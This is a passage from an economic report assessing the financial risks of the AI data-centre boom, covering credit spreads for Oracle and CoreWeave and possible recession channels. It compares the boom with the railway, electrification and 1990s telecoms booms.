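Here s is the yearly premium as a share of the debt, and L is the share of the debt that lenders lose in a default, which traders usually assume is 60%.

| Company and date | Yearly premium, in basis points | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, November 2025 | Under 60 | Under 5% |
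| Oracle, 12 November 2026 | About 300 | 22% |
| Oracle, 4 December 2026 | 385 | 27% |
| CoreWeave, 25 November 2026 | 1,314 | 67% |

The CoreWeave premium comes from Prior (2026), whose headline gives a default risk of 68%. These percentages probably overstate the danger, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking risk. Banks that have lent to Oracle's landlords may also buy the insurance as protection, which pushes up its price.

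The rise began well before the November sell-off. Oracle's premium had reached its highest level in nearly 18 years by early August, soon after the downgrade (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Кредитный риск Oracle вырос до максимума почти 18 лет*).

Lenders to Oracle's landlords already have losses on paper. Dubitsky cites reports that an $18 billion loan for a New Mexico data centre that Oracle is to use traded at 90 cents on the dollar, a loss of $1.8 billion on the whole loan at that price. The borrower is separate from Oracle, but that has not protected the lenders from doubts about Oracle as a tenant.

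### CoreWeave's cost of borrowing

The neocloud CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June. That month it sold bonds yielding 9.675%, and by mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). In late November, Faisal reported that CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18%.

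Baker's figures imply that CoreWeave's shares were worth roughly $24 billion in total on 20 November. The company's debt was already larger than that in June, so the shareholders' stake gives lenders only limited protection.

Higher yields raise CoreWeave's interest costs when it borrows again, which it must do to build what its customers have ordered. Payments on the fixed-rate bonds it has already sold don't change. Repaying a six-year loan takes about 26% more cash each year at 18% interest than at 9.675%. Loans secured on chips should carry lower rates than unsecured notes, but even with a full order book, CoreWeave could still lose money on a customer contract that it priced when interest rates were lower.

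### How losses could reach the wider economy

Most people would first feel a crash when shareholders cut their spending. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a fall in share prices on the scale of the dot-com crash would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. If households spent three cents less a year for each dollar they lost, their annual spending would fall by $600 billion, or about 1.8% of US output.

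Builders would also cancel construction work and chip orders. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, half of the 0.6% he attributes to building and the share boom together. The effect of building is small because most of the money is spent on imports. A $100 project that uses $70 of imported equipment adds only $30 to US output.

Ramzanali cites a much larger figure, that AI investment accounted for over 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025, but that figure includes spending on imported equipment without subtracting the imports. If companies stopped building data centres, imports would fall along with investment, so Taiwan and other chip-making economies would be hit harder than the United States relative to their size.

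Reversing Furman's 0.6% would slow an economy that normally grows about 2% a year, but would not by itself make it shrink. A recession would require share prices to fall below their pre-boom level, or lenders to lend less to other businesses.

Lenders could lose money even if they own no AI debt. The Bank of England warned that investors who lose heavily on shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their own borrowing. Hedge funds are the most likely sellers, because the Fed found that their borrowing was at its highest since records began in 2013.

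### Closer to 2001 or to 2008?

In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman (2026) considers what would happen if AI were a bubble, without deciding whether it is. He concludes that a burst would almost surely cause a recession, probably worse than the one that followed the technology boom of the 1990s. Even if the recession were short, he expects a painfully slow recovery, with high unemployment for several years.

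The two most recent burst bubbles support his point about recovery. The 2001 recession lasted only eight months, but unemployment kept rising until mid-2003. The recession that began in December 2007 lasted 18 months. Nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs because of it, and unemployment didn't return to its pre-recession level until 2015.

In the dot-com crash of 2000, shareholders took most of the losses, though telecoms lenders also lost heavily. After 2007, the losses fell on households with mortgages and on banks with little capital. Household wealth fell by 26% and 10 million Americans lost their homes, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figures cited by Ramzanali.

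Ramzanali fears a repeat of 2008 because AI companies own parts of one another and much of their debt is hard to trace. The comparison is convincing about how hard the losses would be to find, but much weaker about households. The Fed found that household debt was below its historical median relative to the size of the economy. Most homeowners also have substantial home equity, so few would have to sell their homes if share prices fell. Car loans are an exception, with far more overdue payments than usual.

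A recession somewhat worse than that of 2001 therefore seems more likely than a repeat of 2008. The level of household borrowing makes the worst case less likely, but families' larger shareholdings also reduce the chance of a mild recession.

### Why the damage could stay limited

The strongest reason for calm is that the hyperscalers' advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud businesses would keep earning money, and the companies could stop much of their building within a year or two. Baker had argued that cancelling the data centres would probably be good for the companies. He accepts that Google's 10.3% fall in the week to 20 November undermines his view that they might escape without much harm.

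When a hyperscaler saves money by cancelling planned spending, Nvidia, a builder or a neocloud loses the same amount in sales. Long contracts also limit the savings. The Fed pointed to the hyperscalers' cash flow as reassurance, but said only that it had reduced their need to borrow at least until this year.

Banks are in better shape than in 2007, with capital near record levels. Credit investors had also distinguished strong borrowers from weak ones. The extra interest they demanded on investment-grade bonds barely changed between the Fed's spring and autumn reports, and it rose only slightly on riskier bonds. These figures end in late October, before the worst of the sell-off.

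The market fall in November partly tested how far losses would spread. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, but the Bank of England judged that little of the stress had spread to other markets. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, also credited AI investment with supporting global growth.

Its main concern was the financing, which it called "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". As the financing spreads through more markets, trouble in one becomes more likely to reach another. The November losses fell mostly on shareholders, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if a large borrower defaulted.

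### What governments and central banks could do

In both earlier slumps the Fed cut interest rates steeply, from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001 and from 5.25% to almost zero in 2007 and 2008. The next slump would begin with investors expecting further rises. But with rates this high the Fed has plenty of room to cut, and an AI slump would lower inflation by reducing demand for electricians, power and memory chips. The Bank of England suspects that AI borrowing is also raising real interest rates (rates after inflation) around the world, and a slump would ease that pressure too.

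However, conflict in the Middle East has pushed up energy prices, and an AI slump would not end that conflict. If inflation stayed high, the Fed might have to choose between fighting it and supporting jobs. Lower official rates would also do little to help a company such as CoreWeave, whose yield is high mainly because lenders fear default.

The Bank of England warned that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to shocks. Government bond yields in several rich countries are near their highest in two decades. Krugman expects the policy response to be too weak to prevent a painful recession.

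Regulators can encourage banks to keep lending. In November the Bank of England proposed cutting UK banks' capital requirements by 0.3 percentage points, which would free about £100 billion for loans. The cut would help healthy businesses borrow in a slump but also leave banks with less capital to absorb losses.

Ramzanali wants Congress to plan now for higher unemployment benefits and to refuse bailouts for AI companies and the financial firms backing them. He also proposes turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud service. The government could buy them cheaply after a crash, but it would have to act fast, because the chips inside might be obsolete within a few years.

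## How did the railway and electricity booms end?

Many investors in the railway and electricity booms lost a lot of money, but the railways and power stations remained for the public to use. Optimists and pessimists about AI both cite these booms, and usually start by comparing their size with that of the AI boom.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) calculated average yearly investment in several American booms as a share of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. In March the paper put AI at 2.8% a year from 2025 to 2032. By September the estimate was 3.6%, which Peck reported as a larger share than in the canal, railway, highway, electricity and telecoms booms. Other sources give figures for single years. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) covers Britain's railway boom, *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*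 (Ahamed, 2026) covers the American one, and *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) covers telecoms and the hyperscalers.

| Boom | Yearly average | Single year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US canals | Under 3.6% | – | Peck |
| British railways | 5.0% (1845–49) | 7.3% (1847) | Odlyzko |
| US railways | 2.4% (1865–90) | Nearly 5% (early 1870s) | Van Nieuwerburgh; Ahamed |
| US electrification | 1.1% (1905–25) | – | Van Nieuwerburgh |
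| US telecoms | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.2% (2000) | Van Nieuwerburgh; Slok |
| AI | 3.6% (2025–32, mostly forecast) | 1.4% (2025) | Peck; Slok |

The ranking of the booms by investment as a share of GDP depends on the years chosen. By Odlyzko's yearly figures, British railway investment was 7.3% of GDP in 1847, and averaged 5.0% over the five busiest years and 1.9% from 1830 to 1860. The American railway average covers 25 years, including a long slump, while the AI average covers eight years and relies on a forecast with no slump.

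The comparison also depends on the country. Spending 7.3% of today's US GDP in one year would take about $2.5 trillion, three times what the five largest AI builders expect to spend in 2026. Estimates differ even for the same boom in the same country. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, cited by Advisor Perspectives (2025), put spending on American railways at 6% of GDP, compared with 1.2% for AI in 2025.

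Apricitas gets a higher share for AI investment, about 3.5% of US GDP, by counting software and ordinary computers as well as data centres. But IT investment reached nearly 5% in the 1990s boom on Ahamed's similarly broad measure.

As a share of GDP, American AI spending has passed the telecoms boom but is still below the American railway average, and far below the railway peaks. The builders' $800 billion for 2026 is about 2.4% of US GDP, but they spend some of it abroad. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the world market for data-centre network switches is American, in line with where the hyperscalers build. At that ratio, the builders' American spending is about 1.6% of GDP.

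The September estimate's 3.6% average assumes $10.3 trillion of investment by 2032. The March version assumed $8.2 trillion, and the larger total explains nearly all of the increase in the average since then. If companies build only half of the September total, the average falls to 1.8%. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that shortages of power and chips could prevent much of the construction.

### Britain's railway boom of the 1840s

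Britain had an earlier railway boom in the 1830s, about half as large as the one in the 1840s. Its shares crashed in 1837, but many of the lines made good money once they opened. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) presents it as a wildly speculative boom that still paid its investors. The people who had warned against it looked foolish, and those who warned against the 1840s boom had little influence.

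Parliament had to approve each new railway line. It authorised 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Companies sold part-paid shares, for which buyers put down a deposit and promised to pay the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went ahead.

Part-paid shares gave small savers large gains when prices rose but left them with debts when prices fell. Suppose a buyer pays £5 on a £50 share. If fully paid shares rise to £60, the buyer can sell the part-paid share for £15, three times the deposit. If they fall to £40, the buyer still owes £45 for a share worth £40.

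The calls are also why construction continued after investors' enthusiasm faded. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, but railway investment didn't peak until 1847. Nearly two-thirds of all the money invested in British railways by 1850 came after 1845. Shareholders kept paying partly because they thought a finished line with poor returns was better than an abandoned one.

Railway companies hired "traffic takers" to estimate a line's future revenue from the traffic already using nearby roads and canals. This method had worked very well in the 1830s, but it left out some effects of competition between railways, and hardly anyone checked whether the forecasts for all the lines together were plausible.

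Odlyzko calculates that investors were in effect expecting railway revenue to rise from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million by about 1850, more than a tenth of GDP. They were counting on a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles, with each mile earning about as much as before. In 1852 the network had 7,336 miles and earned £15 million. Odlyzko thinks investors would have been fairly happy with about £30 million.

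By the same check, the researchers' estimates for AI of $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year by 2030 equal 7% to 9% of today's US GDP. That requirement is less extreme than it seems, because AI companies sell worldwide and can be paid for work that companies now pay people to do. The railways, by contrast, needed Britain to buy a great deal of transport that nobody had bought before.

### What railway shareholders got

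The best-known index of British railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. An investor who sold after the first 10% would have avoided a further loss of about 60%, though most corrections don't turn into falls that large.

The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway. They had cost £50 when new, risen to £120 and paid a dividend of 10% for some years. Late in 1849 they were worth £20, and she doubted they would pay any dividend that half-year. Charles Darwin did better. His shares were in a stronger company and had fallen by about 55%.

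Low revenue made high dividends impossible. In 1850 the railways' revenue was £12.7 million, or 5.2% of the £245.8 million invested in them. If running costs took half of that revenue, 2.6% of capital was left for lenders and shareholders together. In 1845, before the boom's money arrived, revenue had been 6.9% of capital, and it didn't return to that level until 1855.

People used the track, and goods traffic grew fastest. Goods revenue rose from £2.2 million in 1845 to £7.7 million in 1852, when it overtook passenger revenue. Investors were right to expect the network to grow, but it reached about 24,000 miles only in the early 1920s, roughly the length they had hoped to see by 1850. In 1855 the Economist praised the railways' engineering but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures".

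Odlyzko concludes that railway investors shared a delusion they could have seen through with simple arithmetic. Some later economic historians disagree, because their statistical tests suggest that dividends, growth and risk explain railway share prices throughout the period, without any bubble. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since a price can match current dividends while investors badly misjudge how much new track is coming.

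### American railways and the panic of 1873

American railways relied on borrowing, so their boom ended much more suddenly. The network grew from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and bonds paid for more than three-quarters of construction. Many lines duplicated others or crossed thinly populated country. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of about 350 railway companies were paying dividends.

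The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a railway to the Pacific coast, but by the start of 1873 he had raised only $14 million. According to Ahamed, Cooke then used depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time, to keep construction going. His bank failed on 18 September, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. Within two years, a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest.

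American railway construction recovered after about five years, and the country had two more railway booms and busts before the end of the century. British shareholders in the 1840s had suffered a slow decline because they had no debts to default on. American railways owed fixed interest, so they could go bankrupt if revenue fell short or lenders refused to renew their loans.

### Why electric factories took decades to pay off

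Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories were slow to use electricity. The economic historian Paul David showed in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

Factory layout was the main obstacle to gaining from electricity. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners stacked workshops on several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. Many of the first factories to adopt electricity replaced the engine with one large motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little.

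The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work and switch off those they weren't using. Few owners wanted to scrap a sound building to do this, so the change came with new factories. Manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations.

Coding tools fit this history reasonably well. An agent added to an old process, with the same reviews and tests, is much like a large motor driving a factory's old shafts. But companies can reorganise a software team faster than replace a factory, so the delay should be shorter. We can't conclude from David's account that a technology with little effect today will have a large one later.

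In the 1920s, holding companies borrowed money to buy control of local power companies, and other holding companies then bought control of those holding companies in the same way. Suppose a power company has assets of $100 million, bonds of $60 million and shares worth $40 million. A holding company buys the shares with $25 million of debt and $15 million from its own shareholders. A second holding company buys out those shareholders with $10 million of debt and $5 million from its own shareholders. If the power company's assets then fall in value by 5%, or $5 million, the second holding company's shareholders have nothing left.

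The Dow Jones index of utility shares fell almost 90% between its peak in 1929 and its low in July 1932. Samuel Insull's group of holding companies, one of the largest, collapsed in 1932. The power stations kept running, and demand for electricity fell much less than share prices did. Utilities did not cause the Depression, but the debt of their holding companies turned a modest fall in business into enormous losses.

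### How AI compares

| | British railways, 1840s | US electrification | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of funds | Individual savers | Shares and bonds, often through holding companies | Large companies' profits, and increasingly debt |
| Life of the assets | Decades | Decades | About six years for servers, longer for buildings |
| Speed of adoption | Revenue doubled in five years | Half of factory power after about 40 years | A quarter of US businesses after four years |
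| Who kept the gains | Passengers, shippers and lawyers | Factories and households | Chip makers so far, and users as prices fall |

The AI boom's clearest advantage over the earlier booms was once that the builders funded it mostly from their own profits. But *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from cash flows to debt. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that debt will supply about 40% of the $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers will need for computing from 2025 to 2028. That is well below the three-quarters of funding that debt supplied for the American railways.

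Some projects have much more debt than the average. Lenders put up $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion for Hyperion, the data centre that Meta will rent in Louisiana, so a 10% fall in its value would wipe out the owners' whole stake. Meta's guarantee gives the lenders protection that bondholders of the 1920s holding companies didn't have.

Adoption is the strongest argument for AI. British railway investors would have been content if revenue had risen fivefold in five to seven years, but it rose two and a half times. On Bernstein and Cummings's broadest count, AI revenue must rise five- or sixfold by 2030. The two largest labs more than tripled their combined annualised revenue in the first eight months of 2026. Even with the recent slowdown, AI is much closer to the growth it needs than the railways ever were.

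Fast adoption doesn't ensure that the builders keep the gains. Before the railways, the price of coal could double within a dozen miles of the mine. Railways made coal much cheaper to move, and much of the benefit went to the people who burned it. One American observer predicted at the height of the British boom that lawyers would profit most from it, and Odlyzko says this proved exactly right. Nvidia is in a similar position to the lawyers today, since builders pay it for chips whether or not they later earn enough from them.

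Rivalry between builders also moves the gains to users. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models firms competing for a few dominant positions. Each firm ignores how its spending hurts the others' chances, and together they invest about 50% more than would be efficient. In the model, larger booms also end in deeper busts. This follows from its assumptions about debt and forced sales, and the historical record is too short to confirm it.

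That record is also selective. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) lists the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railways of the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com boom, and says that all ended in recession. The list omits the profitable British railway boom of the 1830s. Canals also failed differently from the others. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) notes that railways made them redundant, and that a better technology could likewise replace today's AI models.

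### What would an AI bust leave behind?

The economist Carlota Perez argues that societies pay for new technologies through financial booms. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she calls the first phase of each revolution the installation period. Investors fund far more capacity than current customers need and bid share prices out of line with what the businesses produce. A crash follows, and then a deployment period in which the rest of the economy learns to use what investors funded. The Takshashila Institution applies her theory to AI and calls the boom a "productive bubble" because the infrastructure will probably outlast the firms that pay for it.

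British railways support part of this theory. The network nearly tripled between 1845 and 1850, and investors would probably not have paid for so much of it if they had known their returns. Much of the network was badly planned, but Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning would probably have done worse, because the planners of the 1840s shared the investors' mistaken ideas.

A useful network does little to justify the bust that follows. The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* points out that the panic of 1873 began a depression that brought high unemployment and lasted for the rest of the decade. The people who lost their jobs were often not the ones who later benefited from cheap transport. A slower boom might also have built most of the same lines.

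Perez's argument is also harder to apply to AI because chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than railway track. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment and $2.6 billion on the building and its power supply. On the usual six-year schedule, about two-thirds of the investment would be written off by the early 2030s. How long chips actually earn money is disputed, as the discussion of depreciation showed.

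A delay in adoption costs more when an asset has a short life. Suppose customers arrive three years late and investors require a 10% return. A railway that lasts 50 years then has to earn about a third more cash in each remaining year than if customers had come on time. A chip that lasts six years has to earn 2.3 times as much, because it has only three years left.

The buildings may not be fully reusable either. Older data centres supplied 5 to 10 kilowatts to each rack of servers, while AI racks can need more than 100. If the next chips need a similar increase, today's buildings will require costly changes. Grid connections and substations should hold their value better, since almost any future data centre or factory could use them. Engineers would also keep what they had learned about building and running AI models.

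Cheap second-hand chips could still help new users for a while. If a crash came in 2027, chips bought in 2026 would have about five years left, and their new owners could rent them out at prices that startups and universities could afford. British railways took ten years after their shares peaked to earn as much on each pound invested as before, so the chips' owners would have about half as long to find customers.

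## How similar was the telecoms boom of the 1990s?

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is the closest precedent for the AI boom, because it too depended on forecasts of demand, in its case for the internet. In 1996 the United States opened its telephone markets to new competitors, just as the public was discovering the web. Established and new companies raced to lay optical fibre, glass strands that carry data as light. By 2002 nearly all the strands were unused and many of the builders were bankrupt, although people were using the internet more than ever.

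### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Many builders relied on an estimate that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It came from UUNet, a unit of the telephone company WorldCom that ran the world's largest internet backbone (the long-distance part of the network). Dreazen traced the estimate's history in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article. In 1997 the software company Inktomi quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, as giving the estimate. The US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998, with WorldCom as its only source, and analysts, journalists and executives then treated it as an official fact.

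Andrew Odlyzko, the historian of Britain's railway boom, was then a researcher at AT&T and one of the first to question the number. He later explained that UUNet's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network, which was taking market share from others. The press and the public assumed they meant the traffic of the whole internet, so UUNet's purchases of equipment were taken as evidence of demand for more equipment.

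Coffman and Odlyzko, who worked together at AT&T, set out to measure the traffic. The government's science foundation had run the backbone until 1994 and kept precise records. The private carriers that replaced it published very little, so the two researchers pieced together estimates from the networks that did, many of them academic. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, put growth at about 100% a year. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, extended the estimates to the end of 2000. Doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by 2^3.65, or about 12.6, each year:

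| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The claim had once been nearly true. Traffic grew about ninetyfold over 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat monthly fees brought in the general public. Growth then slowed to a doubling each year, still faster than for any other communications service, but executives kept quoting the old rate. In 2000 James Crowe, who ran the fibre company Level 3, told analysts that with traffic growing at that rate, fibre could not meet demand within the next few years.

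Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, each of the world's 500 million internet users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second.

Many people also believed that users would fill any new capacity at once. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled its link to the United States and announced that use of the new capacity had been brisk. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third, so the link went from 57–59% full on working days to 31–37% full. The old link had held back some traffic, but much less than the announcement suggested.

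### Capacity up 500 times, demand up four

Builders made a second mistake by applying the internet's supposed growth rate to all long-distance traffic. At the end of 1997 the internet accounted for only a tenth of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks, according to Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*. The rest carried telephone calls and companies' private data, which grew much more slowly. If each part had kept its 1997 growth rate, the whole would have quadrupled in four years:

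| Use | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth a year | Size four years later (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | – | 399 |

Odlyzko estimates that demand grew about fourfold by the end of 2001. Over the same period, builders laid five times as many miles of fibre, and new equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much by sending many colours of light down it. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold. The building made sense to anyone who believed that the internet was doubling every 100 days, because demand would then have grown about 2,500-fold and far exceeded even that capacity.

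In June 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that companies had spent $35 billion in two years laying 100 million miles of fibre around the world, of which only 5% was active. Dreazen put the active share in the United States at 2.7% in 2002. According to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), Odlyzko estimated the waste on unnecessary networks at $150 billion in America and $50 billion elsewhere.

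Some companies denied that there was a glut. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001) reported data from the consulting firm TeleChoice showing that more than 63% of the routes between major American cities were at or near capacity. The low figures for fibre use counted dark fibre, which has no lasers attached and can't carry anything yet, so both sets of figures could be right. Digging the trench is the expensive part, so a sensible company lays spare strands while the trench is open. The spare strands still held prices down, because lighting one cost much less than building a new route.

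Another problem was that the glut was in long-distance networks, which couldn't speed up a household's dial-up connection. By 2002 about 80% of American households could buy a fast connection, but only 10% had one. Similarly, companies that write code faster with AI will buy fewer extra tokens if their staff can't review it any faster.

### The crash

The Nasdaq Composite fell 78%, from a record close of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 to 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002, and didn't pass its old record until April 2015. Large rallies interrupted the fall, including one of about 35% between late May and mid-July 2000. The rebound of November 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the current fall is over.

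Telecoms shares did worse than the Nasdaq. Starr (2002), in *The Great Telecom Implosion*, reported that an index of communications technology companies had lost 86% in two years. Telecoms accounted for about $2 trillion of the $7 trillion the stock market had lost since its peak. Half a million telecoms workers lost their jobs, 23 companies went bankrupt, and lenders would never recover much of the industry's roughly $1 trillion of debt.

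| Company | Business | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | Telephone calls and internet backbone | Largest bankruptcy in US history at the time, July 2002 |
| Global Crossing | Fibre linking more than 200 cities | Bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.5 billion of debts |
| Level 3 | Fibre across the United States | Shares fell more than 95%; $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett helped it survive |
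| Lucent | Network equipment | Revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006 |
| Nortel | Network equipment | Lost $19.2 billion in one quarter of 2001 |
| Cisco | Network equipment | Shares fell almost 90%; the business recovered within two years |

Global Crossing had never made a profit, according to Knowledge at Wharton. WorldCom had more than $7.4 billion of accounting irregularities. Some companies recorded running costs as investments, which spread the expense over many years. A company that treats $100 of this year's costs as a ten-year asset reports only $10 of expense this year, so its profit looks $90 higher. In another trick, two carriers with spare capacity sold each other the right to use it. If each booked $150 million of revenue, the industry looked $300 million larger, although neither company had gained a customer.

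### Suppliers that lent to their customers

New carriers had little money, so equipment makers lent them some. Lucent, the largest, extended $8.1 billion of credit in all, according to InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported that Nortel had $4.1 billion of credit commitments to customers at the end of 2000. The suppliers accounted for these deals in so many ways that investors struggled to see how large the deals were.

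Suppose a supplier makes equipment for $60 and sells it for $100 to a carrier, which borrows the whole price from the supplier. The supplier reports $100 of revenue and $40 of profit, but it has spent $60 and received no cash. If the carrier fails and the supplier recovers $14, it has lost $46 in cash and must write off $86 of the loan. Nortel had extended $150 million to NETtel, a carrier that went bankrupt in October 2000. The highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, so Nortel is unlikely to have recovered more than about 14% of what it had extended.

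Suppliers also find it hard to stop lending. Winstar, which provided business customers with phone and data services, owed Lucent about $700 million when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Winstar accused Lucent of breaking their financing agreement and sued it for $10 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Winstar Files for Bankruptcy, Blames Lucent* (2001). A judge later ordered Lucent to pay $244 million. Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 and 2002 financial years. Treasury & Risk (2002) reported that its new treasurer spent nine months on the resulting cash crisis.

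The loans made the slump worse because the suppliers lost the money they had lent as well as their customers. Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* records that Lucent's workforce shrank from 153,000 in 1999 to 29,800 in 2006, the year the company merged into its French rival Alcatel.

Nvidia's guarantees and promises to customers total about $150 billion, or about a third of a year's revenue at its current pace. Lucent's loans equalled about a fifth of its 1999 revenue. But those loans were 1.7 times Lucent's profit in 1999, its best year, while Nvidia probably earns more than $150 billion a year. As long as its profits last, Nvidia could absorb the loss of every guarantee far more easily than Lucent could absorb its unpaid loans.

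### Why growing use did not protect investors

Users didn't abandon the internet when its builders failed. American backbone traffic rose from between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 to about 100,000 two years later, so it kept roughly doubling every year through the crash. Revenue is traffic multiplied by price, though, and Dreazen reports that bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of two years. For a carrier whose traffic doubled each year while its prices fell that fast, revenue would have halved:

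| Year | Traffic | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 35 | 70 |
| 2 | 400 | 12 | 49 |

Its traffic would have had to grow 2.9-fold a year just to keep revenue level.

Prices fell so far because rival networks undercut one another until they were charging little more than their running costs. Bankruptcy doesn't end such a price war, because a bankrupt carrier's fibre stays in the ground and the company can return without its debts and charge even less. Starr points out that telegraph companies had been through the same thing. The United States had more than 50 of them in 1851, but most failed, and by 1866 Western Union had a monopoly.

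Mobile phones show even more clearly that the rapid uptake of coding tools doesn't make investors safe. The number of Americans paying monthly for a mobile phone rose from 38 million in 1996 to 97 million in 2000, and the industry's revenue more than doubled to $49 billion. An index of wireless companies still fell 89% in the two years to August 2002, partly because the companies had spent so much on networks and licences that they were expected to use up $10 billion of cash in 2002. Investors had also paid prices that assumed revenue would far more than double.

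A company's decision to give Claude Code to all its programmers shows that they want the tool, but not what it will sell for in 2028 or how many other data centres will be competing to run it.

Volume is a poor guide to value in any case. In 2000 mobile networks carried about 1,500 terabytes a month, less than a tenth of the internet's traffic, but earned about twice as much as companies that sold internet connections. Token counts are a poor measure of AI's worth for the same reason.

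### Telecoms and AI, point by point

| | Telecoms boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in use | 2.7% to 5% of fibre after the crash | Chips scarce in 2026 |
| Builders' profits | Many new carriers never made any | The four largest builders' operations bring in over $400 billion a year |
| Main supplier's market value | Cisco: about 30 times yearly sales | Nvidia: about 13 times yearly sales in October |
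| Debt | About $1 trillion, or 9% of US output | $680 billion issued, or 2%, plus some $3 trillion of leases and guarantees |
| Fraud | WorldCom and sham sales of capacity | None proven; the SEC is reportedly examining Nvidia's accounts |
| Revenue growth | Under $25 billion from US internet connections in 2000 | The two largest labs' annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in eight months |

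AI's defenders most often point to capacity in use as the difference between the two booms. Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, argues that AI data centres are struggling to meet demand, whereas the fibre networks sat empty. But this compares AI in the middle of its boom with telecoms after the crash. In 1997 O'Dell said the "capacity crunch is real", and UUNet was rushing to keep up with orders from internet providers. Four years later there was a glut. The chip shortage is some reassurance, because it shows that AI companies have not overbuilt yet, but the JANET link showed that demand can look unlimited until new capacity opens.

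A stronger point in AI's favour is that the companies building the data centres are profitable. *The Capex Cycle* (2026) found in June that companies were still paying for most of the construction with cash from their operations. Amazon and Microsoft could absorb the loss on a failed data centre, while Global Crossing depended on demand that didn't arrive.

The favourable comparison is less certain for debt. The telecoms total covered the whole industry, including established telephone companies with steady income, while the AI total leaves out most of what builders have promised to pay. GSMA Intelligence's *Are we seeing another dot-com moment?* warns that companies in general carry much more debt than in the late 1990s.

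Nvidia's valuation looks safer than Cisco's did, and GSMA Intelligence notes that recent share-price gains have come from higher earnings as well as higher price-to-earnings ratios. But a supplier's earnings can vanish when its customers cut their spending. Lucent earned $4.8 billion in 1999, and an investor who valued it on that profit would have lost nearly everything. The AI labs' valuations are closer to those of 2000. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about 18 times its annualised revenue and 40 times its revenue for the previous 12 months.

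The two booms are hardest to compare on fraud, because it usually comes to light late. WorldCom's false accounts became public in June 2002, more than two years after the Nasdaq's peak. The lack of proven fraud in AI today is therefore only mildly reassuring.

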